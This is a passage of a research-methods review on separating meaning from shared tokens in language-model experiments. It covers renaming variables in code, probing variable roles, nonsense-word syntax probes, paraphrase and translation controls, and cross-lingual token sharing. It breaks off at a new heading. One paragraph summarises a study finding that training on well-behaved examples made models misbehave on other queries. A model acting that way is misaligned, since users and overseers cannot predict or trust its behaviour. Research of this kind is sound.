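| Shuffled | total | price | prices | average_price | Whether it matters which variable has which name |
| Misleading | find_longest | words | best | word | Whether the names can outweigh the code |

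Neutral names are the usual choice for measuring leakage because they remove most of the descriptive content and add no other meaning. Random words also remove the original content, but they add meanings of their own. For example, Le and colleagues used terms from unrelated fields, such as hormone names.

Shuffling variable names keeps the program's vocabulary but assigns the names to the wrong variables. If a score barely changes after shuffling but falls when neutral names replace the originals, it probably depends on which words the program contains rather than on what each variable does.

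Misleading names conflict with what the code does. Shen and colleagues took them from a second program, the donor, and assigned them by type and order of appearance. Using a donor lets researchers check the direction of a change as well as its size. Any disturbance can lower a score, but a shift toward the donor's purpose must come from the names.

### An early test with GraphCodeBERT

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, used renaming to test whether models of code learn more than word patterns. They hid a comparison operator such as "==" in a Java program and asked the model to fill it in. They then swapped the two branches of the "if" statement, so the program would behave the same only if the operator became "!=". A model that had only learned which operator is most common would get at most one of the two versions right.

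GraphCodeBERT, a model trained on code and on the flow of data between variables, answered both versions correctly in 65.19% of cases with the original names and 64.64% after Ahmed and colleagues gave the local variables uninformative names. In a second test, they swapped the two sides of the comparison instead of the branches. The model answered both versions correctly in about 90% of cases with the original names (the paper gives both 89.85% and 90.66%) and 86.11% with the new ones. They concluded that the model captures what programs compute. But they renamed only local variables, so the model could still use method names, which often state a method's purpose.

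The results above are about the model's answers, but Ahmed and colleagues also compared activations, using a version of the lexical distractor. Swapping a program's branches and changing the operator preserves its behavior. The distractor only swaps the branches, which changes the behavior but leaves the text more like the original. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, the version with the same behavior was closer to the original, at an average distance of 0.0000763, compared with 0.0000909 for the distractor. The order was the same in CodeBERT, a similar model. The difference was statistically significant, but the distractor often contains what looks like a bug, which may explain part of its greater distance.

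### The variable-roles study

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, applied a renaming control directly to activations. They studied whether activations contain information about a variable's role, meaning how its value changes as a program runs. They used eleven roles that Jorma Sajaniemi defined in research on how people understand programs. A "stepper", such as a loop counter, moves through predictable values. A "gatherer", such as "total" in the average-price function, accumulates values. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, and a "most-recent holder" keeps the latest.

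Roles make a good test because programmers tend to signal them with names. A probe could learn that variables named "total" are gatherers even if the model doesn't represent what those variables do.

Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that assign roles to variables by analyzing the code without running it. They applied these rules to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, containing about 3.5 million variables, and the rules assigned at least one role to about 1.7 million of them. When a person labeled 660 of the variables, 85.5% of the roles the rules had assigned matched the person's labels, but the rules found only 67.8% of the roles the person saw. The comparison group therefore includes some variables that do have the role in question, which makes the probes look somewhat worse than they are.

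For the main test, they formed 4,238 pairs of variables. In each pair, one variable had a given role and the other did not, but both were in the same programming language and declared in the same way. They also favored pairs with similar lengths of surrounding code, numbers of loops and branches, and name lengths and spellings.

In "total += price", a left-to-right model processes "total" before the rest of the line, so the activation there cannot reflect the update. Vasson and colleagues therefore added a statement such as "print(total)" after the line and took the activation at this new mention. They trained linear probes on activations from four layers of five models with between 2 billion and 12 billion parameters.

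They compared the probes with two text-only classifiers. The name baseline used short letter sequences from the variable's name, and the code baseline used the same kind of sequences from all the code up to the added mention.

Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen variable with the role gets a higher score than a randomly chosen variable without it. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. On the full test set, the five models averaged between 0.906 and 0.913.

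The renaming control used 100 pairs for each role and gave both variables neutral names derived from a code unrelated to the role. It involved no retraining.

| Predictor | AUROC with original names | AUROC with neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Name baseline | 0.602 | 0.492 |
| Code baseline | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| Probes on activations | 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than with neutral names | 0.878 to 0.887 |

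The name baseline fell to chance, which confirms that the renaming removed the information in the names. The probes' accuracy dropped only slightly and stayed about 0.16 above the code baseline's, so the variable's own name cannot explain most of it.

The models may still use names despite the small loss. The name baseline reached only 0.602, partly because Vasson and colleagues had chosen pairs with similar names, so renaming had little to remove. Individual decisions also changed more than one would expect from the AUROC. With the threshold fixed in advance, renaming reversed the probe's decision for 10.8% of the variables with the role and 12.4% of those without it.

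Names were also a weaker surface cue than the nearby code. Across the whole corpus, Vasson and colleagues trained classifiers on text alone and measured average precision, which is high when a ranking puts the variables with the role first. Random guessing scored 0.045, names scored 0.142, and the nearby code with the variable's name hidden scored 0.487. A model can apparently learn a lot about a role from symbols that renaming leaves in place, such as "+=" or "for", without tracking how the variable's value changes.

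### Edits that remove the role

Vasson and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they kept the name and changed the behavior. In the average-price function, replacing

```python
total += price
```

with

```python
total = price
```

turns "total" from a gatherer into a most-recent holder, although its name and nearly all the surrounding code stay the same. They made 1,698 such pairs and used language models to check that each original had the role and that the edit removed it. Neither people nor test runs confirmed these judgments, so some pairs may be wrong.

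The measure was paired accuracy, the fraction of pairs in which the original scores higher than its edited version, with ties counting as half. The probes scored 0.813 to 0.877, depending on the model. The name baseline scored exactly 0.5 because the names were unchanged. The code baseline scored 0.750 because a classifier can learn that a missing "+" makes a gatherer less likely. The probes' lead of 6 to 13 points over the code baseline is therefore the evidence that activations contain more than the local text.

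The probes did much worse on yes-or-no decisions, still classing 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. Paired accuracy can be high despite this, because an edit can lower the score without bringing it below the threshold. For example, if an original scores 2.0 and its edited version scores 1.2, the probe ranks them correctly, but with a threshold of 0.8 it labels both as gatherers.

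Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on original and edited versions, was between 0.610 and 0.637. This implies that the probes classified roughly 94% of the originals as having the role. They still classified about 70% of the edited versions as having it, even though the edits removed the behavior that defines the role.

One likely reason is that the probes rely heavily on cues that the edit doesn't change, such as a starting value of zero, a loop or a suggestive name. The threshold may also contribute. Vasson and colleagues chose it using pairs of variables that mostly came from different programs, and the two scores in such a pair probably differ more than the scores for two versions of the same program. Either way, a researcher who reported only AUROC on matched pairs would have missed the problem.

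The position of the activation affected accuracy even more than the choice of model did. At the variable's original mention in the line, paired accuracy was between 0.495 and 0.594, close to chance. At the end of the statement, with no added text, it was between 0.790 and 0.915. A similarity experiment that compares activations at the original mention might find no difference between the two roles only because the model has not yet processed the text that distinguishes them.

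Vasson and colleagues also tested SAE features. The best single feature for each role had a paired accuracy between 0.622 and 0.713, below the code baseline of 0.750. Probes that combined 64 features reached 0.722 to 0.753, about the same as the baseline. Naming a single feature after a role would therefore rest on weaker evidence than the text provides without any model.

In three Gemma models, removing role-related features during code generation eliminated the role from the program in 244 of 387 cases, but only 21 of those programs passed their tests. The rate was not clearly better than for randomly chosen features. The roles can be read from activations, but the experiment did not show that these features specifically control them.

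### Changes in a model's answers

Most research on renaming studies models' answers, which are easier to measure. Shen and colleagues tested how well models match programs to short descriptions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a description fitted a program with 88.26% accuracy when the program kept its original names, 79.73% with neutral names and 67.89% with misleading ones. Accuracy fell in the same order for three other models.

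They then asked the models to choose between the correct description and the description of the program the misleading names came from. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with both original and neutral names, but only 76.11% of the time with misleading names. It could evidently recognize the program from its code, but the misleading names sometimes led it to choose the other program's description.

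Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo summarize programs in one sentence and measured how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. The score was 18.75 with original names, 16.88 with shuffled names, 14.97 with neutral names and 12.76 with misleading names. Shuffling every token in the program, which destroys its structure, still gave 15.04. Evidently, a summary can score fairly well if the program contains the right words, even in a meaningless order.

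One of Shen and colleagues' tests is closer to a similarity experiment. In code search, a system turns a query and each program into vectors and ranks the programs by similarity to the query. The score is 100 times the average of 1 divided by the correct program's rank. With OpenAI's Text-embedding-3, the score fell from 91.48 with original names to 72.15 with neutral names and 47.21 with misleading ones. With GraphCodeBERT, which Shen and colleagues trained for search, it fell from 93.98 to 79.81 and 45.82. GraphCodeBERT had looked robust in Ahmed and colleagues' operator test, but the two results need not conflict, since an operator depends on nearby logic, while a search query usually describes a program's purpose, which names often indicate.

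These scores show that names affect the ranking, but they do not measure how far the vectors moved. Part of the loss is also legitimate, because names can carry useful information. If a query asks for a function that averages prices, a good search system should use the word "price" in the program.

Shen and colleagues tested this with 317 variables whose type, such as number or list, was clear from the nearby code. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was significant. Names thus mattered much less when the code was enough to determine the type.

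Le and colleagues found larger effects when models had to predict the result of running a program, a task where names should also be unnecessary. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems. "Look-alike" names are made of characters that are hard to tell apart, such as the letter l and the digit 1.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Unrelated field | Misleading | Look-alike |
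|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 82.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 91.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 75.5 | 56.4 |

Misleading names did the most harm in Shen and colleagues' matching task but, on average, the least harm here. They lowered scores by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 14 for look-alike names. If the models had mainly been relying on what names mean, misleading names should have done more harm than look-alike names. More plausibly, the models had trouble keeping similar strings apart while tracing the program.

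Le and colleagues suggest that names also help models recall programs from their training data. They changed the programs' inputs and counted how often a model still gave the answer for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old answer 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. The counts are small, but they suggest that performance drops after renaming partly because models recall fewer memorized answers.

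All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to names.

### Wrong answers and intact activations

A wrong answer after renaming does not show that the activations have lost the relevant information. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) started with programs for which a model correctly predicted a missing type. They renamed variables or types, or removed other type labels, until the model made a mistake. For hundreds of such cases, they subtracted the edited program's activation from the original's at the last token before the answer, and averaged the differences. They then added this average to the activations for other edited programs.

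On TypeScript programs, this corrected 50% to 60% of the mistakes when all kinds of edit were used, and up to 80% when only types were renamed. Random vectors did much worse. Vectors from Python programs worked almost as well on TypeScript, and vice versa, so the vectors probably do not depend on the wording of one language. The models could evidently still find many of the right types. But the method pushes activations toward a correct answer, and does not measure how similar the activations for the two versions were beforehand.

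Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied where in a model a misleading name or comment takes effect. They wrote 45 short Python programs and changed one or two words in each, for example "even" to "odd", so that the wording contradicted the code. Four models often followed the wording when predicting the program's output. Abdelsalam and colleagues then copied individual activations from one version's run into the other's and recorded which copies changed the answer. The important activations were at the changed words in early layers, at a few tokens between those words and the end of the prompt in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers.

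An experiment that compares only last-token activations in an early layer could therefore find that a misleading word has no effect, even if that word later determines the model's answer.

### Nonsense words in ordinary sentences

Researchers can apply a similar control to sentences when testing claims about syntax, the grammatical structure that is supposed to be independent of what the words mean. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) questioned earlier evidence that models such as BERT represent syntax. In "The doctor treated the patients", a probe might connect "doctor" with "treated" because doctors often treat people, without using any grammatical information.

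Jabberwocky probing, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, takes English sentences with known grammatical structure and replaces the content words with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. For example, "The doctor treated the patients" might become "The glorp plunted the snards". Each pseudoword has the same part of speech and grammatical form as the word it replaces, so the correct structure does not change.

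They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both kinds. The perceptron probe predicts which words are directly connected in the sentence's structure, and its score is the percentage of connections it finds. The structural probe predicts how many connections separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and correct distances.

The perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but all three still beat the baselines. BERT scored 20.4 points higher on the nonsense sentences than a probe given only context-free word vectors and word positions.

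Much less of the models' lead over the baselines remained with the structural probe. One baseline ignored the words and always predicted the most common structure for a sentence of the same length. BERT's lead over it fell from 0.078 to 0.037, a reduction of 53%, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017, a reduction of 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that connected each word to the next.

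Both probes had therefore used the meanings of words to predict grammar, but they differed in how much performance they lost without those meanings. Because the probes had learned from ordinary sentences, they may have failed to use grammatical information still in the activations, so Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. Training the probes on nonsense sentences would be a fairer test, but there were not enough pseudowords to do it.

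### What renaming leaves uncontrolled

Renaming removes only the cues that the researcher chooses to change. Vasson and colleagues renamed one variable at a time and kept the comments and all other names, so a comment such as "add up the prices" would still reveal the role of a variable originally named "total". Library names are harder to remove because the program needs them. Shen and colleagues gave each one a new name in an extra line at the top of the program and used the new name everywhere else. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in matching these programs to descriptions was 75.51%, compared with 79.34% for programs that had neutral local names and a similar amount of unused code. The old library names still appeared once in the extra line, so the effect of library names could be larger than this difference.

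New names can also change the number of tokens. If "total" is one token and its replacement is three, every later token moves, and the name has more weight in an average over the text. Abdelsalam and colleagues avoided this by using only replacements that had the same number of tokens as the original in all four models. This keeps the positions aligned but restricts the choice of names. Pseudowords are likely to change the token count too, since a tokenizer usually splits an unfamiliar word into more pieces than a common one. Neutral names such as "var0" and "var1" may also share a token, which can make unrelated variables look alike.

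A drop in the score is also harder to interpret than a stable score, which shows that the original names contributed little. The drop may come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the new text. Shen and colleagues found that inserting unused code, without renaming anything, lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's matching accuracy from 78.27% to 64.00%. The other three models lost less than one percentage point, so researchers have to measure this effect for each model.

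Renaming variables with ordinary words of similar meaning can help estimate how much accuracy is lost to the change itself, because it alters the text but keeps most of the information. In Shen and colleagues' matching task, such names lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for neutral names. Up to two fifths of the loss with neutral names may therefore have come from the change itself, although near-synonyms lose some information too.

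## Building paraphrases and token-matched comparisons

A test of claims about meaning needs two sets of sentence pairs. Pairs in the paraphrase set have the same meaning but share few tokens, while pairs in the token-matched set share most or all of their tokens but differ in meaning. Someone has to write and check these sentences, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning.

A researcher needs both paraphrases and token-matched pairs. Two paraphrases may have similar activations because they share a topic, or because almost any two texts score high in that model. Token-matched pairs show how high a score can get when two texts share tokens and a topic but not a meaning. If paraphrases still score higher despite sharing fewer tokens, the researcher has good evidence that the score reflects meaning. The triplet test by Rizwan and colleagues makes this comparison for one sentence at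 a time.

### One sentence in both sets

Token overlap, also known as Jaccard similarity, is the number of tokens that two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two together:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Token overlap is 1 when the texts use exactly the same tokens and 0 when they have none in common. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, gives the example "Flights from New York to Florida". The table compares this phrase with two of the paper's variants and one further paraphrase, counting each word as one token and ignoring capitals.

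| Comparison sentence | Meaning | Shared tokens | Distinct tokens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights from Florida to New York | Different | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Flights to Florida from NYC | Same | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Planes departing NYC and landing in Florida | Same | 1 | 12 | 0.08 |

The first sentence belongs in the token-matched set, and the last belongs in the paraphrase set. "Flights to Florida from NYC" is an accurate paraphrase, but it shares more than half of the original's tokens, so a high similarity score would be weak evidence about meaning.

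### Generating pairs and checking their meaning

To produce many token-matched pairs, Zhang and colleagues labeled every word in a sentence by its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organization. They then swapped only words with the same label, such as "New York" and "Florida" above. They scored the new sentences with a language model and kept only those nearly as probable as the original, which eliminated about 97% of candidates.

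Five people then judged whether each remaining pair had the same meaning. The meaning was the same in 33% of the swapped pairs from Quora questions and 12% of those from Wikipedia sentences. Assuming that every swap changes the meaning would have mislabeled these pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of the five people agreed.

The paraphrases in one high-overlap dataset came from translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, taking the five best translations in each direction. People accepted 95% of these as paraphrases. Because the dataset was meant to have high overlap throughout, back-translations that differed much from the original in wording were discarded. A similarity experiment needs the opposite filter for its paraphrase set, one that keeps the pairs with little shared wording. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing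 Task* (2021) describes a dataset built to have as little shared wording as possible.

Models of the time did poorly on the swapped pairs. After training on ordinary Quora pairs, BERT identified paraphrases among such pairs with over 90% accuracy but scored only 33% on the PAWS pairs from Quora. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "same meaning" would have scored about as well. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85%. That training also changed the model, so the result doesn't show whether its activations distinguished the pairs beforehand.

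Replacing the human judges with an embedding model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning could reintroduce the leakage. The embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested performed poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed, which is the kind of change a token-matched pair often contains.

### Measuring overlap, length and word frequency

Researchers should count overlap in the model's tokens, since different words can share a token. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "The" and "the". Counting such variants as different understates the overlap, because their embeddings are close together.

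Token overlap ignores word order, so it doesn't show whether two texts share phrases. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) averages three scores: word overlap and the fractions of the original's three-word and five-character sequences that reappear. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have a word overlap of 1 but no three-word sequence in common. Averaging the scores hides this difference, which is visible when they are reported separately.

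Length matters because averaging over more tokens shrinks each token's contribution, as the ten-token example showed. If the paraphrases are longer than the token-matched sentences, the two sets differ in more than meaning. Word frequency can differ too, since a writer who avoids the original's common words often has to use rarer ones.

He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, controlled for frequency when they replaced two-word phrases with unrelated ones. For each phrase, they averaged the frequencies of the phrase and its two words, then chose a replacement with the nearest average. "Police car", for example, became "supermarket city". This matches the average but not the individual frequencies, so a common word paired with a rare one could replace two words of medium frequency.

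### Comparing scores at equal overlap

The last step is to report the score at several levels of overlap. In the ten-token example, two texts that share k tokens have these cosines:

same meaning: (0.01k + s²) / (0.1 + s²)

different meaning: 0.01k / (0.1 + s²)

With s = 0.2, this gives:

| Shared tokens | Overlap | Cosine, same meaning | Cosine, different meaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
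| 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

As before, a paraphrase with two shared tokens scores below a distractor with eight, but at equal overlap the paraphrase always scores 0.29 higher. Shared tokens cause the increase down each column, while the difference between the columns comes from meaning. In real models this difference may change with overlap, which is a reason to report it at every overlap level, not just one.

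*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows how to report overlap alongside a result, though it studies models' behavior rather than their activations. It tests whether training on well-behaved examples can make a model misbehave on other queries, and whether wording shared between the training and test queries explains the effect. It compares results on original and paraphrased test queries, and plots three measures of how much wording the paraphrases still share with the training queries. Paraphrasing made little consistent difference on queries about physical safety. On queries about gender equality, it substantially reduced misbehavior in the Qwen models, but the rate stayed well above the rate before training, so shared wording explains only part of that effect.

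### How paraphrases fail

Names and numbers usually survive paraphrasing. A paraphrase of a sentence about a man called Katz, born in Sweden in 1947, can change the verbs and word order, but it would lose information without "Katz", "Sweden" and "1947". A researcher can keep the same names in the token-matched set, so that they raise both scores, or choose sentences without names. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, asked a language model for sentences without proper nouns.

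Generated paraphrases can also share a style. Acevedo and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give every paraphrase a different grammatical structure from the original, and to limit constructions such as "it was the rules that they followed". It paraphrased "We must carefully observe the rules" as "The rules must be followed with care". A model that often makes active sentences passive will make its paraphrases resemble one another. If the same model also writes the token-matched sentences, both sets will have its style.

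Without such instructions, a model may instead stay too close to the original's grammar. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that all sixteen models it tested reused grammatical patterns from the preceding human message more than those from an unrelated message. The experiment used conversations, but a request for a paraphrase also puts the original text just before the model's answer.

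Finally, a paraphrase can change the meaning. "New York" may refer to the state, whereas "NYC" refers only to the city. A low similarity score could then reflect a real difference in meaning, and this risk grows as the paraphrase gets looser. Acevedo and colleagues asked for "loose" paraphrases. They had fluent speakers check at least 50 translations in each language, but they report no such check of the paraphrases.

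### Idioms in English and Portuguese

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much shared context can affect a similarity score. They studied 280 English and 180 Portuguese two-word phrases, ranging from literal ones such as "economic aid" to idioms such as "grey matter". In each sentence they replaced only the phrase, using a true synonym ("brain" for "grey matter"), a word-by-word synonym ("silvery material"), one of the phrase's own words, or a random phrase of similar frequency.

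They compared averaged sentence vectors from nine models, including Word2Vec, BERT, LLaMA2 and an OpenAI embedding model. In natural sentences, replacing an idiom with a true synonym gave cosines close to 1. Random replacements also scored high, even though they often made the sentence nonsensical, so the high synonym scores alone don't show that the models understood the idioms.

The unchanged words are the likely reason. The natural English sentences averaged 23.4 words, so replacing two left over 91% of the sentence intact. The Portuguese sentences averaged 13.0 words, so replacing two left over 84%. As a fraction of all distinct words across the original and edited sentences, assuming no repeats, the overlap is about 0.84 for English and 0.73 for Portuguese, so it matters which formula a paper uses.

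He et al. correlated sentence length with cosine similarity, using length as a stand-in for overlap because longer sentences keep a larger share of their words. The table shows the range across the nine models.

| Replacement | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| True synonym | 0.44 to 0.71 | 0.26 to 0.66 |
| One word of the phrase | 0.52 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Word-by-word synonym | 0.54 to 0.87 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
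| Random phrase | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.87 |

The correlations were generally highest for random phrases, where little except the unchanged words could make the sentences similar.

He and colleagues then compared only the vectors of the phrase and its replacement, still computed within the sentence. They could do this for eight of the models, since OpenAI's provides only whole-text vectors. All the similarities fell. On average, true synonyms were about as similar to the original phrase as word-by-word synonyms were, and hardly more similar than random phrases. Replacements that kept one of the original words scored higher than any of these. Restricting the comparison removed the overlap from the surrounding sentence but showed that shared words within the phrase also raise similarity.

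The models still showed some sensitivity to meaning. The more literal people judged a phrase to be, the more its true synonym outscored random replacements, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.69 in English and 0.36 to 0.54 in Portuguese. The overall pattern held after He and colleagues removed phrases that shared a word with their synonym. One would expect this link with literalness if the models mostly combined the meanings of the separate words, which works for "economic aid" and "financial assistance" but not for "grey matter" and "brain". The newest of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the result is better evidence about the method than about what current models represent.

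### Averaging sentences that share syntax or meaning

Acevedo and colleagues estimated the part of an activation that comes from syntax or meaning and removed it, rather than looking for sentences that share only one property. They used about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words and the activations of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

Acevedo and colleagues paired each sentence with several "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. For example, "We can barely see the stars" is a twin of "We must carefully observe the rules". Averaging the twins' activations should cancel their different meanings and leave the syntax they share. To isolate meaning, they averaged the activations of each sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

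They then removed the part of the sentence's activation x that points along the average c:

x − (x · c / |c|²) c

Subtracting the whole average from the activations of both sentences in a pair would be a mistake, because it can make them artificially similar. Suppose the two activations and the average, c, are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The activations have a cosine of 0, but after the subtraction both contain −c and their cosine rises to 0.5. Acevedo and colleagues found such artificial similarity in the model's early layers when they subtracted a Spanish translation's activation directly.

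Their similarity score measures whether the paraphrases of each original sentence and its nearest other original are also close together. The score is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if the nearest neighbors always match. Syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers placed the activations of the last six tokens end to end, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones.

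Removing the syntax average eliminated much of the similarity between twins, and removing the meaning average eliminated much of the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the middle layers. Removing averages from unrelated sentences generally had smaller effects. Removing the meaning average left the similarity between twins largely intact. Removing the syntax average lowered the similarity between paraphrases, but it stayed well above the level for unrelated sentences.

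Acevedo and colleagues also ran two tests on the individual sentences. In one, they trained a probe to identify which of 96 part-of-speech sequences a sentence had. In the other, they counted how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences nearest to it, out of more than a thousand. The table gives the best result from any layer.

| Removed from the activation | Syntax identified | Paraphrase in top three |
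|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated syntax average | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| An unrelated meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing the syntax average nearly eliminated the probe's accuracy, but two thirds of the paraphrases could still be found after the meaning average was removed. The meaning average may capture only part of the meaning, or the paraphrases may be findable because they share English words with the original sentences, as translations mostly would not. Acevedo and colleagues excluded only pairs with a word overlap of 0.65 or more, so the remaining pairs could still share words. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" shares three of ten distinct words with its paraphrase. Repeating the test on pairs with no words in common would distinguish these explanations.

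The neighborhood score can also pick up shared wording when a sentence and its paraphrase have no words in common. If two originals both contain "rules" and their paraphrases both contain "regulations", the originals may be neighbors because they share the first word, and the paraphrases because they share the second. Researchers who use this score therefore need to measure word overlap within each set as well as between the sets.

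For paraphrases, the results across layers suggest that this was not the main cause, because paraphrases scored low in the early layers, where token identity is easiest to read. The syntax result is more doubtful. Twins scored high from the first layers, before the model had done much processing, and they have the same kinds of word in the same positions. In the example above, even the words "We" and "the" are in the same positions. Much of the twins' similarity could come from the tokens rather than from a representation of sentence structure.

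### Translation as the strongest paraphrase

Translation removes almost all shared words while keeping the meaning closer than a loose paraphrase does. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compared keywords from English and Norwegian answers to the same questions and found an average surface overlap of 0.017. When it instead used an embedding model to match keywords with similar meanings, the figure rose to 0.530, which shows that the answers had similar content.

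In Acevedo and colleagues' experiment, the similarity between English sentences and their translations was slightly higher than the similarity between English paraphrases, and both changed across layers in much the same way. If shared words had been the main source of the paraphrase scores, translations should have scored lower. Similarity in the middle layers remained high when the pairs shared almost no words, even for Chinese and Arabic, which use different scripts from English.

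Names, numerals and punctuation can stay the same in translation, and related languages share many tokens. English and Spanish both have the word "actor", for example. They also share tokens that differ in meaning, such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. A researcher should measure token overlap for translations too.

### Shared vocabulary during training

Even if two test sentences share no tokens, the model may have learned to connect their languages through tokens the languages shared in its training data. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) studied whether a model trained on a task in one language could perform it in another. For a BERT model trained only on English, success at finding names depended directly on how many word pieces the languages shared, and was near zero when their scripts differed.

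K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested whether a bilingual model needs this overlap. They created "Fake-English" by replacing every character in English text with a different one. Its grammar and word patterns matched English exactly, but it shared no tokens with any other language. They trained each BERT model on either English or Fake-English, together with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They then used only English or Fake-English examples to train the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in its other language.

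Removing all overlap lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points for Spanish, 0.5 for Hindi and 0.7 for Russian. Shuffling the words during the initial training lowered it more, with Spanish falling from 70.9% to 62.5% at the most shuffling. When the Spanish, Hindi or Russian training text consisted of random words at their normal frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. K and colleagues concluded that the models connect languages mainly through their structure.

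Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, found a very different result with left-to-right models. They trained 24 small models on English paired with one of six other languages. For each pair, the languages shared all the tokens they naturally have in common, only the half with the most similar meanings, only the half with the least similar meanings, or none. To stop the languages from sharing a token, they gave it a second ID in the other language, which didn't change how the tokenizer split the text.

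The table shows accuracy on the same kind of inference test that K and colleagues used, after training on English examples.

| Test language | All tokens shared | Similar meanings only | Dissimilar meanings only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
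| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without token overlap, accuracy in Spanish fell by 32 points in Kallini and colleagues' experiment and by 1.4 in K and colleagues'. K and colleagues' models read text in both directions and trained for 2 million steps, whereas Kallini and colleagues' trained for 100,000. The training texts also differed. Whether a model needs shared tokens to connect languages probably depends on how developers build and train it, but neither study isolates which difference matters.

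The table also shows that counting shared tokens can be misleading. For English and Spanish, the two partial settings each shared 16.4% of distinct tokens, but the shared tokens made up 21% of the running English text when their meanings were similar and 77% when they were dissimilar. Sharing tokens with similar meanings still helped at least as much as sharing those with dissimilar meanings in every language except Spanish.

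Kallini and colleagues also compared activations from the middle of each model. They took 500 tokens with similar meanings in both languages and 500 with dissimilar meanings, and compared each token's average activation in one language with its average in the other. They then compared the two groups using Cohen's d, the difference in average similarity divided by the typical spread. A positive value means tokens with similar meanings had more similar activations.

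With all tokens shared, d was between 1.3 and 2.5. When only tokens with dissimilar meanings were shared, d was about 0 for Spanish and German and between −1.0 and −1.6 for the other four languages. In those four, tokens that two languages shared by coincidence had more similar activations than tokens with the same meaning but separate identities, so surface-token leakage was strong enough to reverse the result of a similarity experiment.

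With no tokens shared in the test or training data, d was still between 0.5 and 1.0, so some similarity of meaning remained. But it was not enough for the models to do the inference task. In Arabic, d was 0.65 while accuracy was no better than guessing.

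## Separating prompt format from the property under study

Matching the words of individual sentences doesn't control for differences in format between whole sets of prompts. Benchmark questions follow templates and often have lettered answer options, while chatbot requests are free text and usually shorter. If every example with a property comes from a benchmark and every example without it comes from a chat log, a probe can separate the two by layout alone. Prompts from the same dataset can also have similar activations because they share a format, even when their topics differ.

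### How a dataset's format becomes a label

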